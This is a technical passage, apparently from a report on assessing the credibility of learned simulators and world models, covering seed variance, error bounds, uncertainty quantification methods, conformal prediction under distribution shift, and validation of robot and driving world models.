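Another design in the study by Zhang and colleagues has an error of this kind. It takes only one image at a time as input. Pendulums swinging left and right look identical in a still image if they are in the same position, so the model predicts the same future for both. Zhang and colleagues prove that no network of this design can do better, whatever its size. The two forecasts were identical with both seeds on both machines. The model's prediction error also differed by less than a quarter between seeds.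 Someone who compared only seeds would have worried much more about the three-image design, whose error varied wildly, than about this one, which cannot detect motion.

Even models with different designs can share errors. The four versions of ACE2.5-ERA5 followed the observed warming since 1940 almost identically. Their fault appeared only when McGibbon and colleagues tested for it by rerunning that history with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1940 level while the ocean still warmed as observed. The warming trend after 1980 fell to about half the observed trend. They consider this drop too large to be physical, because a warmer ocean should also warm the land, and conclude that the model uses carbon dioxide as a shortcut for the warming. ACE2, which is ten times larger and has a different time step and loss, had the same fault.

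The same is true of random choices made after training. *StrideWorld* (2026) had video world models follow set routes, then repeated the routes with two new seeds for generating the video. Both new errors pointed within 45 degrees of the original error on 42 to 86 percent of the routes, depending on the model, compared with about 6 percent if the directions were random. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (2026) reports that models of physical systems drifted predictably from the intended behaviour, with similar results for three training seeds.

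The same limit applies to the run-to-run variability that Kirsch and colleagues used for their airfoil surrogate, and to deep ensembles, in which developers use the spread between models to estimate the uncertainty of individual predictions.

### Error bounds from a known equation

If a network solves a known equation, a developer can put an upper limit on its total error. In the earlier heated rod example, the temperature u satisfies −u″ = f and is zero at both ends. Suppose the network's output û is also exactly zero there. The developer differentiates the network twice to calculate the residual, r = f + û″, which shows how far û is from satisfying the equation at each point.

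The error e = u − û then obeys −e″ = r and is zero at both ends. In other words, the error is the temperature the rod would have if r were its heat supply. If r is never larger than ε in either direction, the error cannot exceed the temperature under a constant heat supply of ε. That is ε x(π − x)/2, which is highest in the middle of the rod:

|u − û| ≤ ε π²/8 ≈ 1.23 ε

The residual must be bounded everywhere, not just measured at a few points. Suppose it is at most 0.001 at points spaced 0.01 apart, and the developer can prove that it changes by at most 2 per unit of length. Then it can be at most 0.01 larger between the points, so ε is 0.011 and the network is within 0.014 of the exact temperature everywhere.

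Such a bound covers approximation, sampling and optimization error together, including any error that all seeds share, and applies to one finished network without retraining. In this respect it is better than Richardson extrapolation, which only estimates the error. Neither method shows whether the equation describes the real rod.

Bounds become less useful as problems grow. For a system that changes over time according to dx/dt = g(x), a standard bound is

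error ≤ ε (e^(LT) − 1) / L

where T is the length of the forecast and L limits how fast g can change with x. With L = 1 and T = 10, this is about 22,000 ε, so a tiny residual allows an enormous error. Long weather forecasts are out of reach for this reason. Checking the residual also gets expensive with more inputs, since 100 points along each of six inputs makes a trillion points. A world model trained only on recordings has no equation and therefore no residual.

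Weaker bounds exist for some models without a convenient residual. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) gives bounds for models of atomic forces that cannot fit all their data exactly, however well they are trained. In every test case, the bounds contained the value that a quantum-mechanical calculation later gave. This is good evidence that the bounds hold for similar materials, but they are not proven, as the bound for the rod is.

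### Models too large to retrain

All the substitutes except the error bounds require repeated training. One full run of ACE2.5-ERA5 takes 193 GPU-hours, so four seeds take 772. Its predecessor, which had ten times as many parameters, took 914 for one run. McGibbon and colleagues made seed variance practical to measure by shrinking the model. A learning curve with four dataset sizes, each four times the last, takes about as much compute as 1.33 full runs per seed if compute grows in proportion to the data. Ten seeds would take more than 13 full runs.

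The developer of a model that costs tens of millions of dollars to train will not do this, but could measure the spread on smaller versions instead. *Velocityformer* (2026), which presents a model for cosmology, trained small versions three times each on a small dataset because repeating seeds for every experiment was too expensive. It used the largest spread as the estimate for all versions. McGibbon and colleagues have a coarser version of their model that takes 18 GPU-hours to train and reproduces some of the full model's errors, but they warn that its results may not transfer.

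Evidence from language models suggests that small versions may overstate how much average scores vary between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports a standard deviation between seeds of 0.7 to 1.0 points for a code-writing model with 7 billion parameters, and at most 0.5 for one with 32 billion. But the rate at which the larger model's programs hit resource limits still varied by up to 3.3 points, so a steady average does not guarantee steady behaviour. Variation between training runs can also exceed the usual error bars. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it was about twice the sampling error of a test with 1,000 questions.

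A developer can also repeat only the last stage of training, as D'Amour and colleagues did with BiT. This takes little compute, but it doesn't test the effects of choices already fixed in the first stage, and with BERT they found underspecification in both stages. Saving the model at several points during training gives a learning curve over training length with almost no extra compute. But the saved versions all come from the same run, so they can't replace runs with new seeds.

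When none of this is possible, the developer should say so. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), which reproduces an existing world model, lists its use of a single seed as its first limitation. Its evaluations gave exactly the same outcome every time, but it notes that this doesn't show what another training run would produce.

### Possible maturity levels

These levels for a learned model's solution verification are an illustration, not a published scheme.

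| Level | Data and model size | Repeated training | Errors that all runs may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One test score | One run | Nobody has looked for them |
| 1 | The developer compares at least two dataset sizes | At least three runs, or three of a smaller version, with every discarded run reported | The developer lists known weaknesses of the design and the data |
| 2 | Learning curves for the quantity the decision depends on, with several runs at each size | Runs vary both the seed and the data sample, and the developer reports the spread in each critical condition, apart from test noise | Stress tests in the critical conditions, and a comparison with a model of a different design |
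| 3 | Independent reviewers repeat part of the learning curves | Enough runs to detect a fault of a stated frequency | A proven error bound where an equation exists; elsewhere, reviewers design tests to expose shared errors |

The estimated error has to appear beside the grade, because the three-image world model, whose results differed tenfold between two seeds, could get the same grade as a model whose runs agree to within 1 percent.

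PCMM caps the validation level at two levels above the lower verification level, so a model at level 1 here and in code verification could reach level 3 in validation, even if its developer could afford only one full training run. That seems fair for conditions in which someone has compared the model with observations, because the comparison tests all parts of the error at once. The cap is too generous when the decision depends on extrapolation, because a few runs of a smaller model would then be the only evidence of how large the training error is.

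## Uncertainty estimates from neural networks

Retraining a network shows how much its predictions depend on chance, but someone deciding whether to run a pump through a hot afternoon also needs to know how far off a prediction of 61 degrees could be. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) is meant to estimate this, and developers have several ways to attach a range to a network's prediction.

### What the range has to include

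The pump network has aleatory uncertainty from the thermometer's noise and epistemic uncertainty from the shortage of hot, dry hours in its records. A learned component also has four sources of epistemic uncertainty of its own.

| Source | What it means for the pump network | How the developer can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the network's parameters) | Many settings fit the records about equally well | Compare the predictions of several settings |
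| Architecture | A network of another design might predict something else | Train other designs |
| Sampling | Other records would have produced another network | Retrain on different samples |
| Optimization | Training stopped short of the best fit | Vary the seed and the length of training |

These four sources of uncertainty overlap because a different sample or seed also produces different weights. Adding their variances would therefore count some of the uncertainty twice. Estimating only one source is not enough either. Jakeman and colleagues say that the single estimate some models give of their own error is typically insufficient, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the error in the structure of a purely learned model.

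The aleatory label can mislead when a network is a surrogate for a deterministic simulation. The same inputs always give the same output, so the training data contain no random variation. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained surrogates of car aerodynamics at NVIDIA, and one of them still predicted a large noise term. The researchers interpret this term as simulation detail that the network failed to reproduce. The epistemic part was only about a tenth of the total standard deviation. An assessor who took the rest for irreducible noise would wrongly conclude that a better network could not help.

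### Four ways to estimate it

A deep ensemble estimates uncertainty from the spread between the predictions of networks trained from different seeds, so it misses any error they all share. The spread is also imprecise when there are few networks. Tangsali and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, a standard deviation from five networks is uncertain by about 35 percent.

Bayesian methods replace the single best set of weights with a probability for every possible set. The analyst starts from a prior, which states how plausible each set is before any data arrive, and updates it according to how well each set fits the data D. The prediction is then an average over all of them:

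p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute the exact posterior distribution over a large network's weights, so developers approximate it. In variational inference, they look for a simple distribution, such as a separate bell curve for each weight, that comes close to the posterior. In Monte Carlo dropout, they switch off random parts of the network, repeat the prediction perhaps 20 times, and use the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty estimate. The result is only as good as the prior and the approximation, both of which are hard to check. Dropout also doesn't compare the input with the training data, so the spread may not grow when an input is unfamiliar.

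A Gaussian process does make that comparison. The analyst chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, which usually falls with the distance between them. Suppose the pump's temperature varies with a standard deviation of 10 degrees overall, and the company has one exact record. At a new input whose correlation with that record is ρ, the standard deviation is

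10 × √(1 − ρ²)

which is about 4.4 degrees for ρ = 0.9 and 9.9 degrees for ρ = 0.1. Far from the record, the uncertainty returns to its original size. But this depends on the kernel being right. For complex inputs, developers usually apply the kernel to features that a network has learned, so it can mistake a dry pump for an idle one, as distance in feature space can.

Conformal prediction needs no access to the inside of the model. The developer measures the finished model's errors on records kept out of training. Suppose the pump company has n = 99 of these calibration records and wants intervals that contain the true temperature 90 percent of the time, so the permitted rate of misses, α, is 0.1. It sorts the 99 absolute errors and takes the one at rank

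k = (n + 1)(1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90

If the 90th smallest error is 3.2 degrees, the interval around a prediction of 61 degrees runs from 57.8 to 64.2.

This works because, if the new hour is like the other 99, its unknown error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case it is at most 3.2 degrees. The argument also holds for a bad network, but the intervals will be wide.

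The 90 percent is an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage from a single set may be higher or lower. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) shows that under mild assumptions this coverage follows a Beta distribution, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 99 records and about 1 point for 999. The 90 percent is also an average over conditions. Hot, dry hours make up 0.04 percent of the pump company's records, so the intervals could miss every one of them and still reach the target.

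### How acting on a prediction breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the calibration records and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but a case chosen because of the model's prediction is usually not exchangeable with the calibration records.

Suppose the company uses its network to compare 20 cooling schedules and picks the one with the lowest predicted temperature. Suppose also that all 20 would really lead to the same temperature, that the errors are independent, and that each prediction has a 5 percent chance of being more than 3.2 degrees too low. The company will then pick the schedule with the most optimistic error. The chance that the pump gets hotter than the top of the interval is

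1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Each of the 20 intervals had a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, but the one the company acts on has a 36 percent chance. Real errors are rarely independent, which would reduce this drop, but a planner that searches thousands of options makes it larger.

Acting on a model's predictions also changes the situations in which it is used. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured how such a change affects uncertainty estimates, using 192 recorded robot arm movements and a released world model that predicts what the arm's camera will show after the next movement. The model made larger errors on larger movements (correlation 0.80). They calibrated 90 percent intervals on a mix with many small movements and tested them on a mix with many large ones, such as a bolder controller might produce. When the two mixes were the same, the intervals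 contained 90.2 percent of outcomes. As the mixes became more different, coverage fell to 81.6, then 69.0, then 55.0 percent, although neither the model nor the robot had changed.

Mittal and Gupta repaired the intervals by applying importance weights to the calibration errors. They estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell the two mixes apart, which requires inputs but no outcomes. Coverage returned to 90.9 percent. They also prove that coverage falls short of the target by no more than the total variation distance between the true new mix and the mix that the weights imply. This distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that these two mixes give to any event, was 0.9 points here.

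After weighting, the 500 calibration records had an effective sample size of only about 73. Capping the weights at 5 raised that to 125 but lowered coverage to 83.8 percent. The test was also favourable, because the classifier received the one feature that defined the shift. The guarantee covers only a single step, whereas a robot's later situations depend on its earlier actions. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that the difficulty of evaluating such weights, particularly in high-dimensional spaces, has limited the practical use of conformal methods.

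Reweighting also fails when the predictions change how the world responds. A health model may determine who receives care, so that health outcomes come to differ from those it was calibrated on. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) examines how much extra data a guarantee requires in this setting. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the interval after each controller update by up to a constant times the size of the update. This restores a guarantee if someone knows the constant, which limits how much the behaviour of others can shift in response.

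### Calibration in unfamiliar conditions

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of these methods on shifted data. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 80 percent confident in a group of answers and gets 70 percent right has a gap of 0.10 for that group. The table gives the median calibration error over many altered versions of two datasets, one of photographs with blur, noise and other damage, and one of advertisement click records with some entries replaced at random.

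| Method | Photographs | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.102 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.032 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by one number, which the developer chooses so that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary held-out data. It worked well on ordinary and slightly shifted images but fell behind other methods as the images became more damaged. On the advertisement data, it did worse than no correction. Every method got worse with more shift. Ensembles did best overall, though not on calibration error for the advertisement data.

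These numbers are for networks from 2019. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models stay well calibrated under severe distribution shift, and that some are underconfident. But *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that satellite image models were still poorly calibrated under cloud, and that temperature scaling did not help. The calibration error was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Adding a Gaussian process on top of the network roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

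The NVIDIA study is the most informative for learned simulators. Tangsali and colleagues trained surrogates only on fastback cars, then tested them on new fastbacks and on estate cars, whose rear shape is quite different. They checked how often a 95 percent interval contained the simulated value at each point on the car. They then rescaled the intervals using another 100 fastbacks and checked again.

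| Method | Fastbacks, raw | Fastbacks, rescaled | Estates, rescaled | Chance that an estate gets the higher uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0% | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0.72 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 92.9% | 0.65 |
| Ensemble of five | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 0.88 |

The last column compares a random estate with a random fastback, so 0.5 is chance. Rescaling fixed the uncertainty estimates almost completely for the familiar cars and fairly well for the estates. But the uncertainty grew much less than the error. For the ensemble, the error in pressure was 35 percent higher on estates than on fastbacks, but the stated uncertainty was only 11 percent higher. None of the methods could reliably tell notchbacks from fastbacks, which differ less in shape.

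The results were worse in a test on wing sections, where the surrogates had to predict the airflow at angles up to about 2.5 degrees outside the training range. After calibration inside the range, the Gaussian process's errors outside it were typically 4.7 times its stated standard deviation, and dropout's were twice its own. Dropout's smaller ratio is only weak evidence in its favor, because its predictions were already poor inside the range.

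A world model's uncertainty estimates can also become misleading over long forecasts, because the model feeds its own predictions back in. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied models of the Dreamer type, which predict a compressed internal state instead of whole images. It ran forecasts of 50 steps in four simulated control tasks and used disagreement among five predictors to estimate uncertainty. Disagreement reflected uncertainty well for single steps. Over long forecasts, the predicted states tended to drift back towards familiar ones, where the predictors agreed, even though the real system had gone elsewhere. The estimated uncertainty fell while the error remained. If the familiar states were also rewarding, the model predicted too much reward, which would encourage a planner to choose actions leading to those states.

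Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that disagreement among an ensemble's members ranked a world model's errors only near the training data and became a worse guide further away.

Developers can also train a world model to predict its own accuracy. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that generates video of a robot arm. In one version, the penalty is (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence that a patch of video is accurate and y is 1 if it is and 0 if not. For patches that are accurate 70 percent of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 at a confidence of 0.7 and 0.30 at a confidence of 1, so training discourages overconfidence. Calibration error was 0.073 on a large robot dataset and about 0.10 on 50 recordings with strange objects, lighting or clutter. However, the theoretical guarantee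 holds only within the training distribution. The correlation between confidence and error on the large dataset was also just −0.15, so the model's confidence was a much weaker guide to where its errors were than to how often they occurred.

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) attributes such failures to deriving uncertainty from the prediction. It instead adds a learned measure of uncertainty to each predicted state, which accumulates over the forecast. The paper reports that this method detects drifting forecasts that 17 existing measures mostly missed.

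### Does UQ carry over?

Acquesta describes uncertainty quantification and validation as the areas of existing machine learning research that are "readily transferrable" to credibility assessment. There is a good case for this, since the task is the same for any model and learned models can be run thousands of times with little compute. Conformal intervals also account for errors from every source, even bugs, as long as new cases resemble the calibration data. On familiar cars, 100 extra simulations raised the intervals' coverage from 51 to 95 percent.

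The case against relying on these estimates concerns extrapolation. Acquesta also points out that UQ does not show whether the code has bugs or the model includes the important physics, so it depends on the other elements for this. When analysts extrapolate with a simulation, they rely on tested equations and an estimate of the numerical error. A learned model is weakest in those elements, so analysts have to rely more on its uncertainty estimate, which the tests above show failing under extrapolation. Surrogates can also degrade the UQ of the systems they replace. In *A numerical study into neural network surrogate model performance for uncertainty propagation* (2026), errors on the most extreme samples were about ten times the average error, and extreme samples are usually the ones that matter for safety.

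The methods carry over for conditions like those in the calibration data, but much less well beyond them. PCMM's level descriptions also need rewording. Level 2 requires a sensitivity analysis of most parameters, which makes sense for 30 physical quantities but not for a billion weights that mean nothing individually. Analysts could study the model's inputs and training choices instead. Level 2 also requires them to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, and the car surrogate shows how a formally correct split can be misread. Level 3 allows no significant assumptions, but exchangeability is one, and a planner violates it.

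The biggest gap in the descriptions is that they do not require anyone to test the uncertainty estimate itself. In a simulation, an analyst can trace the spread in the output back to measured inputs, such as weld strengths. In a network, the spread is another prediction, so an assessor should want evidence for it as for any other prediction.

The first thing to check is coverage, and measuring a coverage of 90 percent to within 3 points takes about 384 independent tests. The intervals must also be narrow enough to use, because a range of 0 to 200 degrees will contain nearly every pump temperature. Stated uncertainty should be larger where errors are larger, and it should rise in unfamiliar conditions. Tangsali and colleagues found that the Gaussian process had the best raw coverage and the ensemble was best at spotting estates, so one calibration score is not enough to grade the estimates.

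The tests should also use the quantity that the decision depends on. For a car designer that may be drag, which sums the forces over the whole surface. The ensemble's errors at neighbouring points were correlated, so they cancelled less in the sum than independent errors would. Accounting for this made the standard deviation for drag 15 to 22 times larger. Even then, the stated uncertainty did not consistently show which cars had the largest errors in drag.

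A reworded UQ element might look like this. It is a suggestion based on these results, not a scheme that anyone has adopted.

| Level | Sources of uncertainty | Tests of the estimate | Conditions unlike the calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reports single predictions | None | The developer assumes that nothing will change |
| 1 | The developer estimates at least one source, such as the spread between seeds | Coverage on held-out data | The developer lists conditions in which the estimate may fail |
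| 2 | The estimate covers weights, sampling and optimization, and separates real noise from misfit | Coverage, width and ranking of errors, for the quantity that matters and in each critical condition | The developer tests withheld conditions and inputs chosen by the planned controller |
| 3 | The developer also compares architectures and states which sources remain unquantified | Independent reviewers repeat the tests on new observations | Reviewers measure coverage in use, and the system stops relying on the intervals if it drops |

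On this scale, the robot arm's ordinary intervals would earn level 1, since they reached 90.2 percent coverage on familiar movements. The reweighted intervals might earn level 2 in the last column for a controller that looks one step ahead. A controller that plans 50 steps ahead would need separate evidence for long forecasts, where Berger and colleagues found that a model can grow more confident without becoming more accurate.

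## Comparing learned world models with reality

A good score on held-out records is not enough to validate a learned world model, partly because those records come from the same conditions as the training data and reflect the same habits of whoever was in control.

Suppose the operators of the company's pumps open an extra cooling valve only when a pump is already running hot. A network trained on their records to predict temperature from the valve's position will learn that an open valve goes with a high temperature. It will score well on held-out records because the same operators produced them. But a controller that uses the network to keep the pumps cool will keep the valve shut. The held-out test fairly measured how well the network forecasts temperature under those operators, but it did not test whether the network can predict the effect of opening the valve.

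Jakeman and colleagues want validation data not used in training or calibration, and an error measure that fits the purpose. If people use a model to find the best design, for example, they can measure how far the resulting design is from the true best one. For a world model, the assessor also has to judge how much of the real system the test leaves out.

| Test | What the model works from | What the test can miss |
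|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction | The real current state and a recorded action | Errors that build up over many steps |
| Open-loop rollout | The real first state, its own later predictions and a recorded list of actions | How a controller reacts to wrong predictions |
| Closed-loop use | The real first state, its own later predictions and actions that a controller chooses in response | Situations that this controller never reaches |

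### How errors build up

In a rollout, the model feeds each prediction back in as the starting point for the next. If it adds an error of at most ε at each step, and the system multiplies any existing error by at most L, then the error e after step t + 1 satisfies

e(t+1) ≤ L × e(t) + ε

Suppose each step of a rollout adds an error of at most ε = 0.1 degrees and multiplies the existing error by at most L. Over 50 steps, the total error never exceeds 1 degree if L is 0.9, but it can reach 5 degrees if L is 1 and 116 degrees if L is 1.1. Errors shrink when predicting a pump that settles back to the temperature set by its load, and grow when predicting a pole balanced on a cart. The same one-step score can therefore accompany an accurate long forecast or a useless one.

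In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested video models that predict what a robot's cameras will show. They compared generated video with real video over 40 seconds, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio. A higher ratio is better, and a drop of 6 decibels means the typical pixel error has doubled.

| Model | Seconds 0–8 | Seconds 16–24 | Seconds 32–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 14.05 | 7.24 | 6.88 |
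| Cosmos2.5 | 13.65 | 13.40 | 12.83 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14.35 | 10.97 | 10.09 |
| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 19.82 | 17.52 | 17.41 |

SVD and Wan 2.2 were closer to the real video than Cosmos2.5 in the first eight seconds but much further from it in the last eight, so ranking the three on short clips would have led to the wrong choice for a long task. The memory, which keeps the first frame and a compressed history in view, helped throughout.

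### Testing video models on physics

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether video models follow physical laws. The researchers trained models on simulated videos of simple moving objects, so they knew the exact laws. The models did very well inside the training range and failed outside it. They tended to imitate the closest training example, with colour counting most towards closeness, followed by size, speed and shape. Like the network that predicted orbits without learning gravity, these models had not learned the laws, since a ball's colour has no effect on its motion.

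*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a set of 66 real experiments on topics such as collisions, fluids and magnetism, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives a description and either the first three seconds or a single frame, and must generate the next five seconds. The score measures how closely the generated video matches the real footage in where, when and how strongly things move. Two takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so Physics-IQ uses the difference between them as the ceiling. A score near 100 means that the generated video is about as close to the first take as the second take is.

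In June 2026, *Cosmos 3* (2026) reported that the largest model in its family scored 43.8 from a single image and 59.7 from a video clip. Generating several videos and having a separate model pick the best raised these scores to 48.9 and 63.4. Another kind of test scores a video's contents and its physics separately. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1 for showing the right objects, but 0.69 and 0.68 for physics.

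In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found that 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos had unclear descriptions and 59 showed movement unrelated to the experiment. One description did not give the speed of a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck, and a model generated a ball that stopped. The researchers corrected these faults, changed the scoring and retested six models. Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third and P-Video from fourth to last, so at least 4 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. Anyone who uses a physics score as evidence should check the recordings behind it, as Kirsch and colleagues checked the grit on the airfoil.

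A perfect score would still cover only what happens when nobody intervenes, but a robot's world model has to predict how the outcome depends on the robot's actions. *World-in-World* (2025) tested models in four closed-loop environments and found that visual quality alone did not guarantee success at the task, and that how well the model responded to actions mattered more.

### Ranking robots in a learned world

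Robot developers want to use world models to spend less time testing on real robots. They want to know whether a new version of a policy, the program that chooses the robot's next movement from camera images and an instruction, is better than the old one.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, ran this test in closed loop at Google DeepMind. They adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict the views from four cameras on a two-armed robot, and the policy chose its next movement from the generated images. They tested eight versions of the policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded. The researchers then ran the policies on real robots, in more than 1,600 trials across the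 whole study.

The model put the versions in nearly the right order, but it predicted lower success rates than the real robots achieved. To measure the order, the researchers used the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, one finds the policies that the model places on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real gap in success, and then averages over all the policies. Suppose three policies really succeed 30, 50 and 60 percent of the time and the model predicts 10, 25 and 20 percent. Only the last two are in the wrong order, and their real gap is 0.10, so the violation is

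(0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3 ≈ 0.07

That is a small violation, although every predicted rate is at most half the real rate. Such a model could help a developer choose which version to keep working on, but not decide whether any version is reliable enough to sell.

Choromanski and colleagues also edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, then built matching scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change, though this figure rests on only a handful of points. With unfamiliar objects, all the policies did badly and were hard to rank. The model also helped find hazards. When told to close a laptop with scissors on it, the simulated robot closed the lid on the scissors, and the researchers reproduced such unsafe behaviour with real props. In other rollouts, objects appeared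 from nowhere while the gripper was touching something else.

The highest published agreement comes from a test that is easier than closed-loop evaluation. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six policies on the same 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates. But its world model replayed the actions that each policy had chosen on the real robot, and those actions carry information about what really happened. If the arm reaches back to the table after a grasp, it probably dropped the object, and a model could use that cue without predicting the grasp correctly. In closed loop, the policy's inputs come only from the model, so its actions carry no information about the real outcome.

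World models can also overestimate how often a policy succeeds. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks look easier than they were, although it had only five real attempts for each policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp, especially for policies that seldom succeed. Its own model reduced this fault and cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. Veo erred in the opposite direction, so developers have to measure each model's bias rather than apply a standard correction to success rates.

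How people score the videos can also distort the result. Ma and colleagues had annotators grade long closed-loop episodes, assembled from 324,000 generated segments, on a scale from 0 to 3. In effect, an episode earned two points if its outcome matched the real one and one point if it looked right. Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with this grade. That probably overstates how well visual quality predicts a correct outcome, because the grade includes a point for looking right. Background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45 with the grade, because a model that generates a frozen scene regardless of what the robot does scores very well on steadiness.

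A simulator that matches reality on a few known policies may not match it on the next one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a controller may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

### When a planner finds the model's mistakes

Planning is the most demanding use of a world model because a planner, like the pump company choosing among 20 cooling schedules, tends to pick options whose results the model overestimates. A longer search can make this worse.

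Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the plan after every round of the search to measure how its success changed. One task was to move through a door between two rooms, with 148 different starts and goals. In each round, the planner sampled 300 sequences of actions, kept the 30 that the world model rated best, and used them to sample similar ones in the next round. Its plan worked 56 percent of the time after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60, while the world model's rating of the plan kept improving. By round 30, the planner was failing on 52 percent of the problems it had solved in an earlier round.

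The researchers tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and seven of them lost between 14 and 68 percent of the problems they had solved. The model's predictions did not reveal these failures. On the door task, the predicted cost distinguished failing plans from working ones about as well as chance. Tian and colleagues had more success with a separate check. They trained a small network to infer from two successive predicted states what the robot must have done between them, and penalised plans whose actions did not match. This raised success after 30 rounds from 39 to 76 percent. The outcomes came from a simulator, so the size of the effect on real robots is unknown.

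A developer who tested this world model only on recorded actions would have missed the problem, and one who stopped the search at 11 rounds would have underestimated it. Developers therefore have to validate the planner and its settings as well as the model.

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, tried to identify untrustworthy decisions in advance. They measure regret, the difference in value between the best available action and the chosen one. Their check compares the planner with a policy that always takes one fixed action:

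margin = predicted gain over the fixed action − model error × coverage gap

The coverage gap is large when the planner and the fixed action differ on actions that are rare in the training data. Suppose the model predicts a gain of 0.10, its error is 0.05 and the gap is 3. The margin is 0.10 − (0.05 × 3) = −0.05, so the predicted gain may not be real. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, decisions that passed a version of this check had an average regret of 0.06, against 0.38 for the others. The visual quality of the generated videos did not distinguish good decisions from bad ones. The method assumes that the data record everything that influenced past actions. If the pump operators opened the valve because they heard a noise that no sensor recorded, the check could pass a bad decision.

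### From a good score to safe operation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the evidence into four layers in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey that cites 163 works. Model-level tests check predictions, and planning-level tests check whether prediction errors change the chosen action. Behaviour-level tests observe what happens when a system carries out the action. Operational tests cover monitoring, intervention and updates over time. They found no benchmark that covers all four layers under one definition of a hazard.

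Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second has an obstacle 40 metres ahead and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 19 metres to stop, so the brakes have to act within about 1.4 seconds. A world model that correctly predicts the collision would score perfectly in a model-level test, but the car would still crash if the warning took 2 seconds to reach the brakes.

Wang and colleagues recommend a test that links the model's predictions to the choice of action. An assessor evaluates a fixed set of candidate actions, all from the same starting state, in both the world model and an independent reference, such as a controlled test track. The assessor then reports the regret and the number of hazardous actions the model rated as safe. The test is a proposal, not an established method, and it cannot reveal a safe action outside the set.

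### Learned driving simulators

Early driving world models made errors that any driver would notice. *World Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows one model placing vehicles outside the drivable area and another making parked cars vanish between two frames. Simulators have since improved, and companies now present them as a way to evaluate driving software. The driving company Wayve lists this among the uses of its GAIA-3 model.

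Recorded drives are the obvious reference, but they contain only what happened. If the software under test brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the recorded car behind it will not react and may drive through it. A learned simulator can make the other cars respond, but they may not respond as people would.

Waymo's public Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, statistically compares simulated traffic with recorded driving. Entrants receive about a second of a recorded scene and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times. The score depends on how probable the recorded behaviour is among the simulations, on features such as speed and distance to other vehicles. If the real car slowed to a certain speed and 8 of the 32 simulated cars did about the same, that behaviour gets a probability of about a quarter. This rewards a simulator for covering the range of human behaviour instead of guessing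 one average future. But the recorded drives are mostly ordinary, and none shows how people would have reacted to a different manoeuvre at the same moment.

Some simulators learn only part of the world. OmniDreams generates the camera images inside another simulator, AlpaSim, which handles traffic and physics. An assessor can check the vehicle's motion by conventional methods and validate the images separately by testing whether the driving software behaves the same on them as on real images.

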